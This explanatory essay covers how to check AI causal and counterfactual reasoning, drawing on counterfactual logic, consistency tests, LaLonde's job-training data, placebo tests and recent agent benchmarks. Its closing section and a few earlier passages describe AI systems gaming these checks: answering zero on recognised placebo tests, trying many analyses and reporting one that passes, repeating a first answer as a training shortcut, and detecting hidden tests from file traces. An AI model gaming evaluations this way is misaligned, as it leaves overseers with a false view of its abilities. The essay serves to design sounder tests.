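Reversibility is less intuitive, but without feedback it follows from the other laws. Suppose Omar's decision can depend on Lena's, but hers can't depend on his. If Lena would come when the host makes Omar come, she would come anyway. By composition, making her come would therefore change nothing, so if Omar would come when the host makes Lena come, he would come anyway too.

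Reversibility can fail when there is feedback. Suppose Lena and Omar each come exactly when the other does. These rules have two solutions: both come, or both stay at home. Reversibility would imply that both come on Friday and, by the same reasoning, that both stay at home. Since these contradict each other, reversibility rules out causal models with such a pair.

Real friends can behave like this, so an AI that describes them correctly would break the law. Halpern gives other examples of variables that depend on each other, such as supply and demand, or the populations of rabbits and wolves. A grader can avoid the problem by giving each variable a date. Lena's plan on Monday can then affect Omar's plan on Tuesday, which affects Lena's plan on Wednesday, without creating a loop.

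### Tempting inferences that fail

A grader who invents further rules may mark down correct answers. The most tempting mistake is to assume that if C would follow from A, it would also follow from A and B together. "If the party had been on Friday, Omar would have come" can be true even though he would not have come if it had been on Friday and he had been in hospital. A medical AI can correctly say that a patient would have recovered on either of two drugs alone but not on both, because the drugs interact badly.

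The philosopher David Lewis developed a logic of counterfactuals in 1973 that explains why this inference fails. *Ceteris paribus logic in counterfactual reasoning* (Girard and Triplett, 2016) describes the theory: "If A had happened, C would have happened" is true if, among the possible worlds where A happens, C happens in those most similar to ours. In the most similar worlds where the party is on Friday, Omar is healthy. Adding the hospital to the question changes which worlds are relevant.

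*Valid and Invalid Inference Rules for Counterfactuals* lists a weaker version that is valid. If B and C would both follow from A, then C would follow from A and B together. Logicians call this rule cautious monotonicity, and Halpern (2018) shows in *From Causal Models To Counterfactual Structures* that composition is a special case of it. A fair check therefore has to establish whether B would have happened under A before comparing the answers with and without B.

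Chains of counterfactuals can also fail. If Omar had won the lottery on Friday morning, he would have taken the day off, and if he had taken the day off, he would have come to the party. But it doesn't follow that he would have come to the party if he had won the lottery, because he would have been on a plane to Paris by the evening. The chain is valid only if the second step also includes the lottery win.

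A grader also can't assume that a true counterfactual stays true when its two parts are swapped and negated. Suppose Omar and Lena both came, Omar would have come regardless, and Lena came only because he did. Then "If Lena had stayed at home, Omar would still have come" is true, but "If Omar had stayed at home, Lena would still have come" is false.

Two answers can also seem to conflict because they keep different facts fixed. Girard and Triplett discuss an example that the philosopher Kit Fine used against Lewis. If President Nixon had pressed a button to launch a nuclear missile at the Soviet Union, there would presumably have been a nuclear holocaust. But a world where a small miracle stops the missile seems much more like ours than a devastated one, so Lewis's theory appears to give the wrong answer. Lewis replied that an exact match with our world's history up to the button press matters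 more than an approximate resemblance afterwards.

Girard and Triplett instead add a list of facts that must stay the same, such as the absence of a miracle. Graders could add such a list too. An AI may give different answers about moving the party to Friday depending on whether it assumes that everyone's other plans stay the same, and both answers may be right.

Lewis's logic also permits Lena and Omar's mutual dependence, because it doesn't include reversibility. Halpern gives an example with the same structure, in which neither of two events would happen on its own, but forcing either one would bring about the other. Composition and effectiveness hold in both theories, so they are safer to use in a check.

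### Measuring errors in edited images

Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Axiomatic Soundness of Counterfactual Image Models*, turned the laws into measures of error for models that edit images. Such a model might receive a photograph of a face and have to show the same person smiling. Nobody has the true counterfactual photograph to compare with the result, so the researchers measured three other things:

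- For composition, they asked for an edit that changes nothing and measured how far the result was from the original.
- For reversibility, they asked for a change, then asked the model to undo it, and again compared the result with the original. This makes sense only if the change loses no information, which is hard to know for real images.
- For effectiveness, they had a separate program look at the edited image and judge whether it had the requested feature.

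One test of the measures used colored handwritten digits, where an edit could change a 3 into an 8 while keeping the color. Two deliberately bad models served as references. One always returned the original image, and the other generated a new digit from the description alone. The test also included a variational autoencoder (VAE), which compresses an image and reconstructs it with the new feature, and a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones.

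| Model | Composition error | Reversibility error | Edited images with the requested digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the original | 0 | 0 | 10.5% |
| Ignores the original | 19.0 | 19.0 | 97.1% |
| VAE | 6.0 | 7.7 | 98.7% |
| GAN | 4.9 | 9.2 | 94.3% |

The model that returns the original is perfect on two measures, so a grader who checked only those two would rank it first, even though it never makes an edit. The VAE and the GAN each did better on some measures than on others. The VAE's error also grew gradually as the test was repeated, from 6.0 to 17.4 after ten edits that should have changed nothing. That is almost as high as the error from ignoring the original.

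The same trade-off between making the requested change and preserving the person appeared with faces. A larger model stored each photograph in 42 groups of hidden variables. When it kept all 42 from the original, its composition error for smiles was 3.7 and its effectiveness was 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. Keeping only eight raised effectiveness to 0.93 but also raised the composition error to 20.9.

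The measures also detected the effects of confounding. In one set of training images, each digit had its own narrow range of colors. A VAE trained on them tended to change the color along with the digit. Its average color error after such edits was 10.7% of the color scale, compared with 1.3% for a VAE trained on images whose colors were unrelated to the digits. Giving 1% of the training images random colors and then sampling digits and colors independently from the data reduced the error to 2.3%.

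Monteiro and colleagues could detect this problem because they had a reliable program for reading colors and tested the models on images where color and digit were unrelated. The measures miss mistakes in features that nobody thinks to check. Suppose a model thickens the pen stroke whenever it changes a 3 into an 8, and thins it when it changes the 8 back. The model makes the requested digit, leaves an image alone when asked to, and undoes its changes perfectly, but all its edited 8s are wrong if a real writer would have used the same pen for both digits.

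### Changing a question and changing it back

Lin and colleagues proposed a similar test for language models in February 2026, called double counterfactual consistency. The model goes through three steps in a single response:

1. It answers the original question.
2. It makes a change to the question and answers the new version.
3. It makes a second change that undoes the first, then answers again.

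Suppose a model is asked how much 8 notebooks cost at $2 each and answers $16. It changes the price to $3 and answers $24, then changes it back to $2 and answers again. The model passes if its third answer matches its first, which here means answering $16 again. Nobody has to know the correct answer to run this check, and a model can pass even if both answers are wrong.

The test can be used to reject answers, by sampling new responses until the first and third answers agree. This took 3.97 attempts on average. It can also supply the reward in reinforcement learning. Lin and colleagues tried both with six small open models on the altered arithmetic and programming puzzles described earlier:

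| Puzzles | Results |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic with an added condition | Both uses substantially improved accuracy, and training helped slightly more |
| Arithmetic with irrelevant information added | Both uses helped most models, but Qwen models did worse than with a plain question |
| Short programs with altered text | Llama models improved, and the others got worse |
| Ordinary arithmetic | Little or no improvement over showing the model worked examples |

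The Qwen models' problem came from the worked examples in the prompt, which seemed to disrupt their usual reasoning. When the prompt contained only instructions, rejecting inconsistent answers helped these models too.

The model can see its first answer while it writes the third, so training on this reward encourages it to repeat the first answer as a shortcut. Lin and colleagues found that stopping the training early was key to preventing this. They also suggest running the steps separately and passing each step only the previous answer, but that takes more computation.

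Repeating the first answer is like returning the original image. Monteiro and colleagues could catch that with their effectiveness measure, but double counterfactual consistency has no such check. If the model says that the notebooks would cost $20 at the higher price, it still passes, because the test never compares the middle answer, which is the only counterfactual one, with anything.

Lin and colleagues argue that the third answer depends on the second, but in a single response the model can solve the restored question without using its second answer. Separate steps would make it use that answer. Even then, a model with the wrong rule could pass. For example, a model that wrongly adds $4 to the bill when the price rises by $1 would go from $16 to $20 and back to $16.

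A model can fail the test without reasoning badly about causes. In some failed examples, the model wrote a third question that didn't undo the change. One small Llama model first treated 55 as at least as large as 63, and later restated its change instead of reversing it. A grader could separate these problems by writing all three questions and having the model only answer them.

### Probabilities that contradict each other

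Forecasts must also follow the rules of probability. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) checked language models' forecasts against ten such rules in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. One is that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%. Another is that the probability of A, multiplied by the probability of B given A, must equal the probability of both.

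Paleka and colleagues measured each violation by the profit that a bettor could guarantee by trading against the forecasts. Suppose an AI gives a candidate a 50% chance of winning and a 60% chance of not winning. In a simulated market that uses these forecasts as its opening prices, a bettor can move them to about 45% and 55% and earn about 1 cent whatever happens. They counted a check as failed if the profit was at least that large. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also add up to 10 points more or less than 100%, but they would earn the bettor almost 6 cents, because correcting an error of the same size is more profitable near 0% or 100%.

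They then compared consistency with accuracy, using questions from prediction markets and news articles whose answers had since become known. A positive correlation means that forecasters who contradicted themselves more also had worse Brier scores:

| Measure | Market questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| A, B given A, and both | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same rule with three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
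| An event and its opposite | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| "A or B" compared with A and with B | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Errors on a general knowledge exam | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The combined checks predicted accuracy only slightly better than the exam did, so much of their success may come from more capable models doing better at everything. A second way of measuring violations gave higher combined correlations (0.85 and 0.66). The first two checks in the table look more useful, since they did well on both sets of questions and with both measures. A third check that also uses conditional probabilities had correlations close to zero on the news questions. Paleka and colleagues tested only a small group of models from 2024 and left out forecasters that did worse than always answering 50%.

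They also tried to improve forecasts by making them consistent. They used a program to put related questions to GPT-4o-mini and replace its forecasts with the ones the bettor would choose. This made the forecasts more consistent on the rules the program used, but did not reliably improve their accuracy or their consistency on other rules. For instance, in the election example, the correction lowers the forecast of the candidate's chance from 50% to 45%, which makes it less accurate if the true chance is 80%.

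An AI that always answers 50%, whatever the question, passes several of the checks, including the one for opposites. It fails the rule about A and B, which requires an answer of 25% (50% of 50%). Using many kinds of checks makes it harder to pass without forecasting well, but a model trained to pass them could still learn other ways to do so. Paleka and colleagues also published 3,000 checks for questions that resolve in 2028, which will show whether consistency predicts accuracy over several years.

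Even the most successful check needs care with causal questions, because "B given A" is a forecast, not the effect of an action. In the earlier example, the chance that the company's board would replace the chief executive was 50%. The chance of a profit was 40% given a replacement, but 60% if a coin flip caused the replacement. The chance of a replacement followed by a profit was 20%, which is 50% of 40%. A grader who put the causal answer of 60% into the formula would expect 30% and wrongly conclude that the AI had contradicted itself.

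The right check for the causal answer is composition, the principle that forcing the board to replace the executive changes nothing if it would have done so anyway. The 20% of cases with a replacement and a profit therefore count towards the causal answer, and the 50% of cases without a replacement could add between 0 and 50 percentage points. An AI that gives these forecasts contradicts itself only if its causal answer is below 20% or above 70%.

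### Consistent answers about the wrong world

Adding more laws would not fix the weakness of these checks. Halpern proved that the three laws, together with ordinary logic and the rule that every variable has exactly one value, are complete, meaning that any set of answers that obeys them all is true in some causal model. The theorem covers definite answers about finitely many variables, each with finitely many possible values, in models whose equations always have exactly one solution. For models without feedback, a rule against causal loops replaces reversibility.

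The proof builds the model from the answers. It first extends them, without breaking any law, until they cover every possible question about the chosen variables. Each variable's equation then consists of the answers that specify what its value would be if we set all the others. The laws guarantee that these equations reproduce all the remaining answers, including those about setting only a few variables or none.

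A grader who finds no contradiction has therefore learned only that the AI's answers describe a possible world. In the earlier coin example, one AI could say that a treated patient would have recovered anyway, and another could say that the treatment was necessary. At most one is right, but both could answer every further question about the patient without breaking a law or disagreeing with the results of any trial.

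Even checking that the answers fit together can be difficult. Halpern showed that deciding whether a list of answers fits any model without feedback is NP-complete when the number of variables can grow, so there is no known method that is fast in every case. Checking small groups of answers is easier but can miss contradictions. Suppose an AI says that Lena's decision affects Omar's, Omar's affects Pia's, and Pia's affects Lena's. Any two of these claims fit a model without feedback, but all three together form a loop.

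An AI can also avoid contradictions by claiming that no action makes a difference. If it were asked what would have happened under another treatment, in another job or with another government, it would always describe what actually happened. These answers obey all three laws and agree with every observed outcome. A grader can refute them only with evidence about what actions do, such as a trial in which treated patients recovered more often than untreated ones.

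## Testing a method where the right answer is already known

A trial can refute a single answer, but it can also test the method that produced it. Researchers apply the method to ordinary records about the same treatment, without using the trial's result, and check whether they get the same effect. If they do, they have some reason to trust the method on questions that no trial has answered.

### LaLonde's test

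The economist Robert LaLonde published the best-known test of this kind in 1986. He used data from the National Supported Work program, which provided up to a year of training to people with very poor job prospects, such as former offenders and high school dropouts. The program picked its trainees at random, so comparing them with the control group gave a reliable estimate of how much the training raised earnings. LaLonde then replaced the control group with people from two national surveys and tried to reproduce the trial's estimate with the statistical methods of the time.

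LaLonde mostly failed to reproduce the trial's result from the survey data. The trial had found that training raised men's 1978 earnings by $886, according to Imbens and Xu's *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (2025). His regression estimates ranged from about −$15,600 to +$1,700, and how well a regression fitted the data was little help in choosing among them.

Researchers now usually study a subset of these men whose 1974 earnings are also on record. The training raised this group's 1978 earnings by $1,794, perhaps because they had been out of work for longer.

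| Group compared with the 185 trained men | People | Average earnings in 1975 | Trained men's 1978 earnings minus the group's |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trial's control group | 260 | $1,270 | +$1,794 |
| Current Population Survey (CPS) | 15,922 | $13,650 | −$8,498 |
| Panel Study of Income Dynamics (PSID) | 2,490 | $19,060 | −$15,205 |

The trained men had earned about $1,530 in 1975. The survey comparisons make the training look very harmful because most of the survey respondents were much better off to begin with. A method has to correct for this confounding to get from −$15,205 to $1,794.

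Modern methods rely mainly on survey respondents who resemble the trainees. Many use the propensity score, the estimated probability that a person with given characteristics is in the treated group. When Imbens and Xu applied a range of these methods to the CPS data, all the estimates were positive and several were close to $1,794. With the PSID data, they ran from $4 to $2,420. For LaLonde's original, larger group of men, most estimates were negative, although the trial had shown a gain. Most methodological studies use the subset combined with the CPS, which therefore seems to be an unusually easy test.

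Even there, a good average estimate could hide large errors. Estimates for men with different characteristics ranged from −$5,667 to $7,102, while those from the trial data ranged only from −$236 to $3,817.

### Effects that should be zero

Researchers usually have no trial to compare with, but they may know of an effect that must be zero. In a placebo test, they apply the same method to that case and check whether it produces a nonzero estimate. In the Freeciv forecasts, the condition that changed nothing was a placebo of this kind.

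LaLonde's data allow a placebo test, because the training took place after 1975 and can't have affected earnings in that year. When Imbens and Xu used 1975 earnings as the outcome, the trial data gave an effect close to zero, as they should. With the survey data, every method produced a large negative estimate, even after Imbens and Xu trimmed the samples to make the groups more alike. The trained men were already earning less than survey respondents with similar recorded characteristics.

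Some methods had therefore come close to $1,794 on data that failed the placebo test. Without the trial's result, a researcher could not have known that those estimates were accurate and would have had good reason to doubt them.

Medical researchers call the variables in such tests negative controls. A negative control outcome is one that the treatment can't affect. For example, a flu vaccine can't prevent deaths in summer, when the virus hardly circulates. If vaccinated people die less often in summer too, they were probably healthier to begin with. In *Frequency and impact of confounding by indication and healthy vaccinee bias*, Remschmidt, Wichmann and Harder (2015) reviewed 23 studies that estimated the vaccine's effect outside the flu season. In nine of them, the estimated effect was significant even after adjustment for differences in health.

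A negative control exposure is a treatment that can't affect the outcome. *Negative controls* (Penning de Vries and Groenwold, 2023) mentions that a study of whether the drug isoniazid causes liver injury used 37 such exposures. The spread of the 37 estimates shows how large a false effect the method tends to report. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) explains how researchers can use that spread to correct the confidence interval for the drug they are studying.

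### What a failure shows, and a pass doesn't

A failed placebo test shows that the method reports an effect in these data where there is none, unless the result is due to chance. It doesn't show why, and Penning de Vries and Groenwold point out that the cause could be measurement error or the way people entered the study instead of confounding.

A failure also doesn't show how wrong the main estimate is. Suppose vaccinated people have 20% fewer deaths than others in summer and 40% fewer in winter. If their better health lowers deaths by the same 20% all year, the vaccine prevents a quarter of winter deaths, because 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. But if their better health lowers deaths more in winter, the vaccine prevents fewer, perhaps none.

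The main analysis may already have corrected the problem. Imbens and Xu couldn't adjust for 1975 earnings in the test because those earnings were the outcome, but they did adjust for them when estimating the effect on 1978 earnings. The failed test could simply mean that 1975 earnings are an important confounder, but it could also mean that something unrecorded, such as perseverance, affects both participation and earnings.

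Passing a placebo test doesn't prove that the main estimate is free of confounding. Two biases may have canceled out in the placebo test but not in the main analysis. The placebo outcome may also have different confounders from the real outcome, which is why Bots and colleagues require a negative control for confounding to share the real outcome's confounders.

The test may also be too weak to detect the bias. Suppose a method's estimates are $1,000 too low, and the placebo estimate has a standard error of $800. A standard test at the 5% level would detect the bias only 24% of the time, compared with about 91% if the standard error were $300. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) describes the philosopher Deborah Mayo's principle that passing a test supports a claim only if the test would probably have detected a flaw if one existed.

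Imbens and Xu give an example of a more convincing pass, from a study of how lottery prizes affected winners' earnings. The study had earnings records for the six years before the win. Earlier earnings are a good placebo because whatever makes some players earn more after the draw probably made them earn more before it.

### Netflix's oci-agent

AI systems now do this kind of analysis. In June 2026, Netflix released oci-agent, a workflow for estimating effects from observational data, meaning records of what people did without random assignment. It could estimate whether playing a Netflix game makes people more likely to keep their subscription, since the company can't randomize who actually plays. Chou, Alexandre and colleagues (2026) write in *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference* that such estimates have no ground truth outside simulations and rare benchmarks.

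A data scientist writes a plan for the analysis, and a language model carries it out using a fixed set of statistical tools. A second AI role, the critic, then reviews the results, checking whether the treated and untreated groups have similar recorded characteristics and whether both include enough comparable people.

An internal Netflix analysis sought to estimate how a new type of entertainment affected subscriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, working from the plan alone, ran a reasonable regression and wrote a polished report. With oci-agent, the same model produced an estimate a quarter as large. The critic had detected that most members had almost no chance of trying the new entertainment, so the early users were unusual. The workflow then limited the comparison to members who were neither very likely nor very unlikely to try it.

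The smaller estimate is probably more trustworthy, but Netflix has no trial to confirm it. Part of the drop may also come from the change in who was included, because the effect on those members could differ from the effect on everyone.

Chou and colleagues therefore tested oci-agent on 231 synthetic datasets from a 2016 competition, for which they knew the true effects. The critic used the diagnostic checks to grade each estimate, rating 192 satisfactory and 39 unsatisfactory. The satisfactory estimates had significantly smaller errors, and their confidence intervals contained the true effect closer to the intended 95% of the time. In practice, the critic's ability to sort estimates could be as useful as the accuracy of the estimates, because people can use its ratings to decide which estimates to ignore.

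### Calculation or recall

Chou and colleagues also ran LaLonde's test on oci-agent, but the figure of $1,794 appears in so many papers that a language model could reproduce it from its training data. Vivalt avoided this leakage by using new trials, but Chou and colleagues were using an old one, so they had to disguise the data. They drew new samples from the records, renamed the columns and added a fixed amount to every trained man's earnings, which changed the true effect by the same amount. The shifts ranged from minus two to plus two times the original effect.

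| Amount added to trained men's earnings | True effect | Answer from memory | Simple comparison with the PSID |
|---|---|---|---|
| −$3,588 | −$1,794 | $1,794 | −$18,793 |
| $0 | $1,794 | $1,794 | −$15,205 |
| +$3,588 | $5,382 | $1,794 | −$11,617 |
| Change per extra dollar | $1 | $0 | $1 |

When the researchers pasted the disguised data into the model's prompt, its estimates rose by about 80 cents for each extra dollar and were almost never very close to the published figure of $1,794. The model was therefore using the data and not just reciting that figure. An 80-cent rise would also fit an answer that was four fifths calculation and one fifth memory, so the test doesn't rule out some recall.

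A high slope doesn't mean that the calculation is any good, either. The simple comparison with the PSID has a slope of exactly 1 and is always about $17,000 too low. Chou and colleagues therefore measured accuracy separately, using 20 disguised samples for each survey:

| Method | Error with the PSID | Error with the CPS |
|---|---|---|
| Simple comparison, original data | 948% | 574% |
| Always answering zero | 100% | 100% |
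| oci-agent (median) | 52% | 19% |

For an effect of $1,794, the medians correspond to errors of about $930 and $340. When the model wrote its own analysis code without the workflow, it didn't reliably do better than an answer of zero, even when told to use a suitable modern method.

The critic certified the estimate for only one of the 20 PSID samples, because too few survey respondents in the others resembled the trainees. This was sensible, given the large errors. But the critic checks only recorded characteristics, so it can't detect hidden differences that a placebo test might reveal. The 19% error with the CPS is therefore less reassuring than it looks. Imbens and Xu's methods also came close to the right answer with that survey, but all of them failed the placebo test.

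In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) used a similar disguise for 18 questions about gene activity in cells. They made versions of each dataset with the evidence for the answer removed or reversed. Claude agents were right 95% of the time with the original data, but also 83% with no data. They met three conditions together only 41% of the time: they answered correctly, reacted when the evidence was missing and followed it when it was reversed. In one run, an agent noticed that a gene was missing from the data and named it anyway as the only option left. On ten of the questions, hiding the gene names raised the share of runs that followed reversed evidence from 58% to 93%. The agents could evidently analyze the data, but often relied on what they already knew.

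### Code that runs and gives the wrong estimate

Zhang, Parra and colleagues (2026), in *CAUSALVERIFY*, separated the steps at which an AI's causal analysis can go wrong. Their benchmark checks whether a model recognizes the right type of method, specifies the analysis correctly, writes code that runs and gets the right estimate. The right estimate is what a standard method gives on the same data, and an answer counts as correct if it is within 50% of that. These are the results for seven models on 100 synthetic datasets:

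| Model | Code ran | Right estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 94 | 88 |
| GPT-5 | 76 | 72 |
| GPT-4o | 78 | 62 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51 | 50 |
| o3 | 50 | 46 |
| Gemini | 32 | 32 |
| Kimi | 45 | 10 |

Of the 426 analyses that ran, 15.5% gave either a wrong estimate or no estimate that the scorer could identify. With a tolerance of 10% instead of 50%, that share would be 27.2%. These models are no longer the latest. Gemini's score is low mainly because more than half of its responses reached the length limit.

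The models' written conclusions were a poor guide to whether their numbers were right. A simple keyword search found that the text stated the true direction of the effect in 67.8% of correct analyses and 60.0% of incorrect ones. Agreement between models can also be misleading. In an early version of the benchmark, models from two companies both gave an estimate of 5.075 when the correct answer was 1.428.

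In a harder test, nine models read descriptions of 23 real economics studies and committed to a design before seeing any data. Each model then wrote a program to analyze synthetic data with the same structure as the study's data. The models got both the estimate and its standard error right in 15.0% of cases. That share rose to 51.5% when they received a reference design with instructions on details such as how to calculate the standard error.

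Most of the remaining failures were programs that didn't run. For the designs where both of a model's programs ran, the share of correct results rose from 35.9% to 98.5%. The models had only one attempt, so an agent that could fix its own code would probably do much better. Claude models had helped write the reference designs, which may have favored the two Claude models in the test. Without those two, results improved from 9.3% to 39.4%.

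CausalVerify tests whether a model carries out a method correctly, not whether the method's assumptions hold. ARA, a system described by Girshovitz, Zeltzer and Gilad-Bachrach (2026) in *Automated Synthesis and Adversarial Validation of Executable Causal Research Pipelines*, also tests whether its own code detects violated assumptions. It creates one synthetic dataset where the assumptions hold and up to three where they don't. The code has to find the planted effect and report the planted problems, and the agents that write it can't see the answers.

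On 33 real datasets, ARA's estimates weren't consistently closer to the benchmark's than Claude Opus 4.6's estimates from a single prompt. For clearly worded questions, ARA failed to give a confidence interval 11 times, compared with 7 for Opus. Some of ARA's 11 cases were ordinary software failures, but in others it had reported that the data couldn't support a causal claim. A grader who only compares numbers would mark both as failures, although reporting that may be the best possible answer.

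### How an AI could game the tests

An AI that recognizes a placebo test can pass it without being any better at estimating effects. If it sees that the outcome is 1975 earnings and that the job training came later, it can answer zero. Training an AI on such tests could teach it to do that, leaving its estimates of the effect on 1978 earnings as biased as before.

An AI can also pass a placebo test by trying many analyses. Suppose a biased analysis has a 10% chance of passing. If an AI tries 20 independent variants and reports the one that looks best, it has an 88% chance of finding at least one that passes. In human research, keeping only the data that pass such a test can similarly bias the results, as Bach, Klaassen and colleagues (2025) warn in *Sensitivity Analysis for Treatment Effects in Difference-in-Differences Models using Riesz Representation*.

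The grader should therefore hide which questions are tests. With LaLonde's data, a grader could delete all earnings after 1975, move the training date back to the start of that year and present 1975 earnings as the outcome. Some hidden tests also need effects that aren't zero, or an AI that always answers zero would pass them all. The grader can create these effects by adding a known amount to the treated group's outcomes, as Chou and colleagues did.

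Hiding a test takes care, because files can contain traces of editing. While Zhang and Li were developing their tests, one agent used a file name stored inside a compressed file to detect a change. Zhang and Li then passed every version, including the original, through the same program so that only the evidence would differ.

Using many tests makes it harder for a biased method to pass by luck. The biased method in the earlier example had only a 24% chance of failing a single placebo test. Suppose a grader uses 20 such tests and rejects any method that fails at least four. If the tests are independent, the grader will reject the biased method 74% of the time and an unbiased one less than 2% of the time. Tests that use the same records aren't independent, so 20 outcomes from one survey provide less evidence than 20 separate datasets.

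The grader also has to choose the tests and the pass mark beforehand. Bots and colleagues recommend specifying in advance what will count as a null result, since otherwise a researcher can explain away an inconvenient one. This matters for benchmarks too. Zhang and colleagues changed CausalVerify's scoring after collecting most of the outputs, and the share of analyses that ran but were marked as failures fell from 56.1% to 15.5% of those that ran. They had reasons for the changes, and the ranking of the models stayed the same, but someone who wanted a particular result could have chosen the scoring to get it.

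Even a well-hidden test loses value once it is published, because later models may train on it. Graders can reuse LaLonde's data by adding a new secret amount each time, which makes the old answer wrong. But the trained men would still differ from the survey respondents in the same ways, so an AI could learn the right correction for this one dataset. Graders would need data from other trials to tell whether the AI had learned anything more general.
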